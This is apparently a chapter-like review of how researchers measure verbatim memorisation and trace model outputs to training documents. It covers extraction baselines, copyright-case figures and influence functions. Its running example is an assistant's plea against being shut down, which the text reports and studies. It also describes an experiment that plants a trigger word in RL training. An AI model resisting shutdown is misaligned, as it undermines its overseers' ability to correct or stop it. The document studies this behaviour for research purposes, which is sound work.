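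Extraction still has some value as evidence. Cooper and colleagues object that studies of "unseen" text often overlook near-copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats one such experiment by removing every exact occurrence of 1,000 memorised sequences before training a model. Many of the texts its model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate. Removing exact copies of a licence can leave versions that differ only in the year, so a model that still completes the licence may well be remembering those versions.

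### A baseline from unseen text

To estimate what is predictable, Cooper and colleagues repeat the extraction test on the same model with comparable text that it cannot have memorised. Morris and colleagues instead give the same text to two models.

They score each candidate passage by how probable the model makes it, then score N unseen passages of the same kind and length, the controls. For a candidate s, they calculate

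p-value of s = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) ÷ (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls match or beat the candidate, the value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A researcher who decided beforehand to accept a 1% rate of false alarms would conclude that the model memorised the passage. If 40 controls matched or beat the candidate, the researcher would make no claim either way, because the test can fail to detect memorisation.

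The researchers applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written after its training ended. With greedy decoding and a 10-token suffix, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be guesses. With a 50-token suffix, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Studies that count short matches without such a comparison can greatly overstate memorisation.

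For whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired a book in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author as a control. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. That novel quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already memorised, so they removed quotations of that kind. They used the probability of the most probable remaining 50-token passage as the threshold for the earlier book.

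These thresholds ran from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are this small because any particular stretch of ordinary prose is very improbable. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.3, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but only 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. There was almost no evidence that it had memorised any of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

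Most of that text would never appear in a reply. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if up to five tokens in each passage could differ. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that "extractable memorisation" should require both a score above the threshold and a realistic chance of producing the text. Anyone who suspects that a model's plea against shutdown is a quotation also needs evidence of both, because users are very unlikely to be reading a line that the model has stored but would almost never write.

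Near-copies are harder to count than exact ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 million ways to replace one token in a 50-token passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that almost all of these have practically no chance of appearing, such as versions of a famous text with "jazz" in place of "the". It adds up the probabilities of only the likelier variants, which gives a minimum for the true probability of a near-copy with much less computation.

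The comparison depends on finding suitable controls. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Conan Doyle, so a researcher would have to use other mysteries that the model has not seen, and some of the difference might then come from Conan Doyle's style.

### Guessed and recalled passages

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier classify individual matches as guessed or recalled, which a comparison of rates can't do. Their classification depends on how much of the suffix can be predicted from the prefix. They start with 64-token passages whose second half a Pythia model completes exactly. They class a passage as guessed if it follows a counting or repeating template, or if about half of the suffix overlaps with the prefix. They class the rest as recalled.

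One guessed passage is drawing code in which each line joins the next numbered point to its partner, and it occurs only twice in the training data. A recalled passage comes from a news article about the Germanwings pilot who crashed his plane, and it occurs 783 times.

Dentan and colleagues tested whether this division reflects anything inside the model. They trained image-recognition networks to tell guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages apart using only the model's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each earlier token. The networks scored 89.0% on the hardest class, compared with 64.7% for an earlier four-class scheme. Guessed passages depended most on the model's early layers, and recalled ones on its last.

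This success follows partly from the definition, because the rule identifies a guess largely by repetition, which leaves visible diagonal lines in the attention weights. Repetition doesn't explain as easily how the networks separated recalled passages from ones the model failed to complete. All the experiments used Pythia models, so the layers may differ in other models.

The earlier scheme had a separate class for passages that a model seemed to have memorised from five copies or fewer. The networks often confused this class with the others, and Dentan and colleagues suspect that such memorisation is mostly an illusion produced by templates and uncounted near-copies. Zhang and colleagues' high scores for single documents don't contradict this, because they trained each model for 60 passes over its data. If a model quoted the lighthouse story exactly and only one copy had been found in its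 training data, the first step would be to look for others.

### How often models copy

How much a model copies varies widely by model and by book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested a range of books on models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce an entire Harry Potter novel almost word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that commercial products can also reproduce text from books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book when simply asked to, though extraction did not always succeed.

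In these studies, researchers were trying to obtain copies. The lawsuits against OpenAI have also produced figures for ordinary conversations. The table gives the results in the brief that OpenAI filed in the news publishers' cases on 4 September 2026, including OpenAI's account of what the publishers' experts found.

| Whose expert | What the expert did | Result, according to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
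| OpenAI's | Searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles | 24 verbatim copies, or 0.00012% |
| The publishers' | Ran several analyses of conversations | From 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| OpenAI's | Collected over 68,000 outputs about 710 articles | No copies |
| OpenAI's | Tried to force copies of 19 articles with over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of the text |
| Three publishers' | Tried to force copies with over 250 million prompts, some of them on unreleased models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

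OpenAI said in a filing in the authors' copyright cases that at most 0.00007% of conversations reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

The publishers dispute OpenAI's account. In a July motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to find that the copying was substantial and systematic. Safeguards also affect the figures, because conversations from after OpenAI installed a filter against such copying show what the filtered product reproduces, which may be much less than the model could. In March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million outputs from before the filter was installed, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary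 in IP Suit* (2026).

The percentages in the table measure different things, even if they are all correct. A rate of 0.00012% means about 1,200 copies in a billion conversations. The 2.5% figure is the share of articles that experts could partly extract. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the *New York Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.5% of six million is 150,000. The rate per conversation is more useful for studying a model's behaviour because it suggests that long exact copies of these articles explain very little of what ChatGPT normally writes, although it doesn't measure close paraphrase.

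### When the wording changes

Some researchers have stretched the idea of memorisation to cover answers too short for a verbatim test. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, look for pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and count how often they occur together in the training data:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both phrases ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

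If "capital of Australia" occurs 1,000 times, and 800 documents contain both it and "Canberra", the estimate is 0.8. Wang and colleagues then rank the pairs twice, once by this estimate and once by the probability the model assigns to the answer, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. They call this agreement distributional memorisation. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They tested Pythia models of many sizes on four sets of tasks.

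| Task | Agreement with the training data | Change in larger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Strongest, above 0.35 | Rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (MMLU) | Generally weaker | Falls |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the training data |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | The rankings diverge further |

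The contrast between trivia and translation is plausible, because a model can only recall a fact that appeared in its training data, but it can translate a sentence that nobody has written before. The mathematics result is weak evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems. "Memorisation" is also too strong a word for what this measures, since a model that learned from 800 differently worded documents that Canberra is the capital of Australia would score highly without copying a sentence from any of them.

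Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, test directly whether models perform as well when questions are reworded. They replaced nouns and verbs in standard test questions with synonyms, most of them rarer in the training data, and ran four Pythia and OLMo models on both versions. Accuracy fell by 16% to 28% of its original level on three tests of comprehension and common sense, and by 7% to 16% on tests of grammar. In one of the common-sense tests, the model chooses the more likely cause or effect from two options, so guessing would score 50%. OLMo 7B dropped from 85% to 65% on this test, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

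Some synonyms will have changed the meaning, but probably too few to explain this. Another model judged that 94.67% of a sample of the reworded sentences meant the same as the originals. A more serious difficulty is that unusual words make a sentence harder to understand, even if the usual version was never memorised. Scores for verbatim memorisation also did not predict which questions the models got right. The models apparently depend on familiar wording without having stored the questions.

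This affects the rewording test for the shutdown plea. If a model pleads less often when the user announces the shutdown in unfamiliar language, it may have been reciting a story, or it may just be worse at everything in unfamiliar language. To tell which, a researcher would also have to reword prompts for an unrelated behaviour and see how much that behaviour weakens.

Detecting reused plots and characters takes another kind of test, such as Chen and colleagues' count of shared events and characters. There is much less evidence on newer models for this kind of reuse than for verbatim copying. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce copying as a model writes, includes a small experiment with Chen and colleagues' test for characters. The prompts are single sentences of plot summary, such as one in which Theo and his mother visit the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The method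 reduced the reuse of characters with less damage to fluency than the alternatives, but the paper leaves a fuller evaluation to later work. It also notes that such a test makes little sense for news, where the people and events are facts.

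## How does training data attribution trace a behaviour to documents?

Training data attribution works back from one model output, called the query, to the training documents that made it likely. It does this by scoring each document for its contribution to that output. Researchers can use it when extraction tests don't help, such as when a model generates a plea against being switched off in words nobody has written before.

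Most attribution methods start from a counterfactual: how would the model behave if its developers had left this document out? To find out directly, a researcher would train the model twice, with document z and without it, and compare the loss on the query q:

leave-one-out effect of z on q = loss on q after training without z − loss on q after training with z

A positive effect means the document supported the reply, which becomes less probable without it. Zhang and colleagues' memorisation score is based on a similar comparison for a document's own text, but in attribution the query and the document may share no words. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) traced a reply in which an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

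This takes one training run per document, or a billion runs for a billion documents. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues put the cost of pre-training a large model in the millions of dollars. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from the model they already have.

### The influence function

The standard estimate is the influence function, which comes from the statistics of the 1970s. Instead of removing a document, it considers what would happen if the document counted slightly more or less. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n documents. Give document z a small extra weight ε, and the quantity to minimise becomes

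(1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] + ε × L(z, θ)

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ε = −1/n document z drops out.

At the minimum, the gradients of all the documents cancel. A small change in ε upsets this balance, and the weights shift until the gradients cancel again. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slopes change as the weights move. The Hessian, H, is a square table of these rates of change, with one row and one column for each weight. Writing g(z) for the gradient of document z, the new balance requires

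H × (shift in the weights per unit of ε) + g(z) = 0

so the shift is −H⁻¹ g(z). Multiplying it by the query's gradient g(q) gives the change in the query's loss, and setting ε = −1/n gives

leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Researchers usually drop the 1/n, which is the same for every document, and call the rest the influence of z on q.

Take a model with only two weights and a query whose gradient is (1, 2), so its loss is twice as sensitive to the second weight as to the first. Document A has the gradient (3, 0) and document B has (1, 1). Without the Hessian, the two documents tie:

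A: 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3
B: 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

Now suppose the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each document's first number by 4 and leaves its second unchanged:

A: 1 × 3/4 + 2 × 0 = 0.75
B: 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1 = 2.25

Changing the first weight slightly raises the training loss four times as much as changing the second by the same amount. Document A has a large gradient, but only on the first weight, so it moves that weight little. Document B has smaller gradients on both weights, but the second moves more easily and matters more to the query. Leaving out B should therefore raise the query's loss three times as much as leaving out A. With 1,000 training documents, the increase would be about 0.00225 without B and 0.00075 without A.

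### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which is too large to store or invert in practice. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compare three common substitutes for it and try a refinement of the third.

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradSim (gradient similarity) | Nothing: all directions count as equally stiff | None |
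| TrackStar | Averaged products of the gradients of training documents and queries | One pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer of the model | One pass |
| EK-FAC | The K-FAC matrices, with the amount of curvature in each direction measured again | Two passes |

K-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient is a product of the signals coming in and the error signals coming back, and K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a table of 10¹² entries with two tables of a million each. The further correction in EK-FAC made little difference in Sindlinger and colleagues' trials, where its rankings correlated with K-FAC's at 0.97 or higher.

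Attribution also requires the gradients of the training documents. Computing them for a whole pre-training corpus would take as much computation as pre-training itself, and a simple implementation would repeat the work for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried scoring only the 10,000 documents that shared the most words with the query, but they warn that this filter misses documents related to it only in meaning. As an alternative, they compressed the gradients of many queries so that they could score a larger, unfiltered sample against all of them in one pass. Even then they searched only a fraction of the corpus, so the top-ranked document may not be the most influential one in the training data.

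Researchers often adjust the score as well. A document with an unusually large gradient can rank high for unrelated queries, so Sindlinger and colleagues normalise the gradients, dividing each by its length so that only their directions are compared. In the two-weight example, this gives A a score of 0.24 and B a score of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. But a third document with the gradient (0.1, 0.1) would also score 0.98, although leaving it out would have a tenth of B's effect. Normalised scores therefore don't estimate the size of the leave-one-out effect. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high for questions of fact, which the researchers attribute to the normalisation.

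A second adjustment isolates one feature of the query by subtracting the document's influence on a wrong answer that differs as little as possible from the right one:

contrastive score of z = influence of z on the right answer − influence of z on the wrong answer

A sentence about a boy's broken arm should influence "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally, so it should score near zero when the two are compared. For the shutdown plea, a researcher could compare "I would rather you didn't shut me down" with "I would rather you did". The result depends on the alternative, because comparing a polite plea with a rude one would pick out documents about manners.

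### Searching for similar documents

BM25, the usual baseline, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both methods need much less computation than influence functions, but neither uses the model whose behaviour needs explaining. They would rank a story the model had never trained on as highly as an equally similar one from its training data, so the documents they find may not have caused the behaviour.

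Text searches such as BM25 are sometimes used as stand-ins for influence functions, but Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found that the rankings have little in common. They ran twelve methods on seven models, each fine-tuned for five tasks, and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind, such as two based on gradients. Between different kinds, it passed 65% only for word search paired with embedding search. These results don't show which kind is right, but they do rule out treating a BM25 ranking as a low-compute version of an influence ranking.

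To test whether influence methods identify real causes, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without every sentence that their filters matched to a grammatical feature or a fact. They kept the questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, so the sentences had very probably caused the correct answers. They then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by the contrastive score came from the removed group.

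| What the sentences contained | Right and wrong answer | Best influence method | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There" with a quantity word | There are few cars / There are all cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
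| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | Up to 35% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest throughout. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, but this was an easy test for it because the two answers differ by a single word, and a search for that word will almost always find a match. Many of the sentences counted as misses were still related to the query, so the influence methods may have found more than their scores show. On this evidence, these methods work, but not well enough to treat every document in a top ten as a cause.

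### Models that have not reached a minimum

The derivation requires that training reached a single best set of weights, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers stop training a language model well before that, and its loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. In the two-weight example, a curvature of −1 for the second weight would change B's score from 2.25 to −1.75, so a document that made the reply more likely would appear to have made it less likely.

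The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and to add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it measures. Grosse and colleagues explain that the result approximates what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on the document while staying close to its present weights and outputs, rather than how a model that never saw the document would behave. They expect the method to miss cases in which a document helped a complex mechanism to form early in training.

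A more exact method follows the actual training run. Each update starts from the model weights left by the previous one, so a researcher can calculate how counting one document slightly more or less would have changed the final model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this calculation when training is long enough, even if the loss has many minima. This helps explain why influence functions work as often as they do.

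In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) carried out the exact calculation for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, as it trained on instructions and answers. They repeatedly removed a random 1% of the examples, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

Each query takes about as much computation as the training run itself, so this method has not replaced the approximations. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by running the calculation on weighted combinations of queries and estimating the individual scores from the results. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, both far smaller than a commercial assistant.

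### The case against influence functions

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the most critical study. The researchers fine-tuned two models of seven billion weights on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether each method traced a harmful reply to a harmful example. With equal numbers of each, three influence methods were right at least 92% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% of the examples were harmful, the same methods were right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, which is worse than the 8% expected from picking at random. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the query with its activations on each example, was right 97.7% of the time.

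Scores below chance suggest that a few harmless examples ranked first for almost every query, perhaps because their gradients were large. Normalising the gradients might have helped. Li and colleagues also assumed that the most influential examples for a harmful reply must be harmful ones, which favours a method based on similarity. But they also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected for three other tasks. Models trained on the activation method's examples did better on two of those tasks, so the assumption can't explain the whole result.

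They offer three explanations. First, damping can outweigh the curvature and leave little more than gradient similarity, which is consistent with the close agreement they found between methods with and without a Hessian. Second, nobody can say when fine-tuning has converged. Third, and most fundamental in their view, influence functions measure changes in a model's weights, which need not match changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the weights equally far, by 0.13 on their measure, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests.

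This last argument is weak because the formula accounts for the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. In the two-weight example, moving the second weight a small distance changes the query's loss twice as much as moving the first weight the same distance. Ilyas and Engstrom also found evidence against the argument. They confirmed that the older approximations can fail completely on a fine-tuned model, but when they calculated the influence exactly, it predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly. The fault therefore seems to lie mostly in the approximations.

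### Two models from the same data

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores of three well-known methods, including influence functions, are inconsistent when the training data is reshuffled. A document that seems responsible for the plea in one run may matter much less in another.

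Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by holding the starting weights and the order of the training data fixed. Their predictions describe how one model would have turned out with different data, which suits an investigation of a model already in use. A developer about to train a new model without certain documents needs to know what usually happens, and would have to average over many runs.

An average over training runs can also hide an important effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show a small example in which removing one data point barely changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between runs. They propose measuring influence as a change in the whole distribution of models that training could produce. For example, every run might produce a model that pleads in half its conversations. If removing a document made half the runs produce a model that always pleads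 and the other half a model that never does, the average rate of pleading would stay the same even though each model's disposition would be very different.

### Effects that belong to groups

Researchers predict the effect of removing several documents by adding up their separate influence scores. This works if each document contributes independently, but not if the documents can replace one another. If the training data contains ten copies of the lighthouse story, removing any one copy has almost no effect, just as a much-repeated film line can score near zero on Zhang and colleagues' measure. The ten scores then add up to almost zero, even though removing all ten copies could make the line about counting ships disappear. Calculating the scores exactly wouldn't help, because the effect of removing one copy really is tiny.

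The correlation of 0.97 for Gemma-2B comes from experiments that removed examples at random. The chance that a random 1% of the data includes all ten copies of a story is about 1 in 10²⁰. A developer who wants to stop the pleas would remove related documents together, and predictions that are accurate for random sets of documents may be wrong for related ones.

When a theme is spread over many thousands of texts, no single score will stand out, and the ten top-ranked documents may account for very little of the total. The researcher has to add up the scores of the whole group and then, ideally, train a model without those texts to check their predicted effect.

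### When the model writes its own training data

Attribution is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from answers it has written itself, called rollouts. Removing one rollout slightly changes what the model learns, so it writes different answers from then on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that these later changes are part of the effect to be measured, and that a calculation on a fixed record of the training data leaves them out.

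In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. After a short warm-up on ten examples, he rewarded a model with 1.5 billion weights for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", but only early in training. In a very similar experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining had weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

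Between 38% and 42% of the rollouts that the attribution methods selected were the rewarded ones, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The training algorithm compares the rewards within each group of answers, so the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. The bonus made the rewards unequal, so the steps that contained it had larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but could not identify which rollouts taught it the behaviour.

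Scoring rollouts one at a time did not solve the problem, because the model also assigned the highest probability to rollouts containing "QZXBT", and that probability alone identified them at least as well as the gradients did. After Nautiyal corrected for it, the results varied between training runs, and in one case a fresh set of answers from the same model reversed the result. He concludes that no result from a single run is reliable. His experiments cover one small model, one algorithm and one planted word, so other settings may be easier.

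Attribution may still be useful in reinforcement learning when nobody needs to identify the exact cause. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses it to filter out rollouts that may have reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and some filtering mistakes are acceptable there. Nautiyal also found one signal that held in all three runs. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a consistent direction, but the rest of the answer had obscured it. Scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts might therefore work better, though a plea against shutdown has no single distinctive word to score.

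## Do the documents that attribution finds share the model's words or its theme?

If a model copied a reply from its training data, the documents that most influenced the reply should repeat its wording, whereas if the model generalised, they should share only its theme. Researchers first checked this on large models by reading the documents that influence functions ranked highest. More recently, they have also removed such documents, retrained the model and measured what it lost.

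### One plea in a small model and a large one

In the shutdown conversation that Grosse and colleagues traced, the user says that an experiment is over, and the assistant replies that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". The researchers ranked 512-token passages of training text by their influence on this reply, using models with 810 million to 52 billion weights.

For the smallest model, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings with the conversation but had little or no connection with its meaning. One is about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had got used to "existing under their own authority". Another is about an Israeli government that has lost its majority and so has no right to "continue existing".

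For the largest model, the top passages shared little wording with the reply. In one, from a sequel to *2001*, HAL 9000 counts down to an engine firing while the crew prepare to leave it behind, and a crew member comes to believe that HAL is lonely. In another, a man dying of thirst in a desert waits to see whether a snake will bite him. A third describes a day of chronic illness as a quarrel between parts of the body. In all of them, someone faces an end or a parting and wants to carry on. The passage about illness came from a search limited to documents that shared many words with the query, and even in that search the top result resembled the reply mainly in theme.

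Other replies showed a similar change with size.

| What the model wrote | Influential passage, 810 million weights | Influential passage, 52 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refusal to trade safety for helpfulness, which it calls a race to the bottom | Remarks on parody that contain "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing an AI agent's objectives |
| A joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about Nickelback, a band the reply mentions | A parody in which Brexit splits a Scottish island |
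| A sum about selling clips | A legal dispute over the clips that held up an elevator | A worked calculation of an average number of friends |
| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | A textbook passage that states this | Economics notes that state this |

Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the study as showing that influence follows surface features and not meaning. That describes the 810-million-weight model well, but not the 52-billion-weight model.

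Grosse and colleagues generally left out passages in which nearly all the influence fell on a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. Such passages are the most likely to match on wording alone, so the published examples may make influence look more thematic than it is. But the researchers applied the same rule to small and large models, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between the models.

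Hand's complaint about the chart in *Nichols* also applies here, because "someone wants to carry on" would fit a great many stories. A reader can't tell how much the match means without knowing how many randomly chosen passages fit the same description. The small model is a rough control, since its top passages didn't fit.

A translation test depends less on subjective judgement. The researchers took the ten English passages with the most influence on the reply, translated the conversation into Korean and Turkish, and calculated the influence of the same passages on the translated replies. That influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size. A Turkish plea shares almost no strings with an English novel, so the larger models must connect the two through something closer to meaning.

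### Word order and layers

Even in large models, a passage's influence depends on its word order as well as its meaning. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and calculated how much various training sentences would help a model supply the name. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence dropped, and deleting the description made no further difference. The little influence that remained therefore came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" itself.

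The same was true of translation. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin version, had an influence of 0.116 on a translation from English into Mandarin. When the Mandarin version came before each English sentence, the influence was 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

The researchers suggest that this follows from how the model processes text. It represents the words it has read from the lower layers upwards, and uses the upper layers to predict the exact next word. A sentence that begins with Pfaff's name trains the model to read the name, not to write it. But their calculation covers only small changes to the finished model's weights, so a full training run might still connect the two orders.

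Averaged over many queries, influence was about equal in the lower, middle and upper layers, but the most influential documents differed between these groups of layers. In one reply, the assistant wrote that it wanted to become super intelligent in order to "survive and thrive". When the researchers used only the upper third of the layers, the most influential passage was a business text about organisations that "survive and thrive" in changing markets. When they used only the middle third, it was an essay on a robot that disables its own off switch so that it can keep fetching coffee. Calculating influence from the last layer alone, as many earlier studies did to save computation, would therefore tend to find shared phrases and miss shared themes.

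For famous quotations, influence was concentrated in the upper layers. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier similarly found that passages recalled by Pythia models depend most on the last layers.

Grosse and colleagues also tested the method by tracing six well-known passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina* and part of the Gettysburg Address. The top 100 results for each contained nearly identical text. Influence functions can therefore detect verbatim copying, but the researchers found no clear case of it in the assistant's ordinary replies. A borrowed plot would be harder to recognise, and they accept that they may have missed subtler kinds of memorisation.

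No single passage accounted for much of a reply. An influence of 1 means that a passage multiplies the reply's probability by about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 means that it raises the probability by about 11%. In the eight replies plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The plea against shutdown seems to have come from a great many passages, including HAL's farewell.

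### Learning a method

A model's reply to a mathematics problem may share a method with its sources. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that solves a problem retrieves the answer from its training data or applies a procedure learned there. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple problems to each of two Cohere models, which had 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The problems involved two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, or linear equations. For every question and problem, they ranked the same five million training documents by influence.

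The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answer to a mathematical problem almost never appeared there, even when it occurred elsewhere in the five million documents.

A document that strongly influenced one slope problem also tended to strongly influence other slope problems with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in three of their four combinations of model and task, but not among factual questions. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the model learned a procedure, because slope problems also resemble one another in wording. The contents of the documents are better evidence, because for most of the slope problems, the top 100 documents included several that worked out a slope in code or mathematical notation.

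Individual documents also influenced the mathematical replies less than the factual ones, relative to how much information each reply contained, as one would expect if the model combined many demonstrations of a method. In a separate check, Ruis and colleagues removed influential examples from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model and retrained it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random, so the rankings identified examples that affected accuracy, at least in fine-tuning.

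The study covers only simple problems, and it shows models applying a method across problems of the same type, not from arithmetic to equations. But it separates two kinds of resemblance that the word "theme" can cover. A worked slope problem has the same subject as the model's reply, and it also shows the steps the model needs.

### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Influence functions may seem to be failing at an easy task if the top 500 documents lack the answer to a factual question almost half the time, or more than half. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Tyler Chang and colleagues compared their TrackStar method with BM25, a word-search method, and found that BM25 was better at finding the documents that state a fact. An earlier study by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues also found that BM25 did better than a gradient-based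 method.

But the documents that state a fact may not be the ones that influence the model's answer. Thousands of documents state that Paris is in France, so removing any one of them would change almost nothing about how a model completes "Paris is in". A sentence that mentions France before Paris may also contribute little, if the word-order result holds here. By contrast, an article that mentions France thirty times but never mentions Paris can make "France" a more probable answer to any question about a country. BM25 would find the sentences with both names whether or not the model had learned anything from them.

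*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of relevance that such comparisons can confuse. A document may be relevant because the fact follows from its text, or because training on it changes the model's answer. BM25 can perform best under the first definition and still be little help to a developer deciding what to delete. But when an influential document doesn't state the fact, a researcher can't easily tell whether its influence reflects something real about how the model learned or is just noise.

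Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by influence for a model trained on Wikipedia, then categorised the top ten for each fact. About 66% named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. A few used the right phrase about the wrong place, such as "capital of" in a sentence about Germany.

Some of these may be errors, but a mention of one place can affect the answer to a question about another. The original model got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, apparently because Warsaw was a strong competing answer. When the researchers removed the sentences about Warsaw and retrained the model, it correctly chose Prague.

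The test is less reliable for facts than for grammar. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could identify that named both things the fact connects, and for less common names they removed sentences that named either one. The Wikipedia model's accuracy still fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, perhaps because it could learn the facts from spellings that the filter missed or from related facts. The researchers could therefore assess attribution only on the 261 facts that the model got right before the removal but not after. On those facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences that attribution found named both things, compared with 35% for a model trained on a more varied collection.

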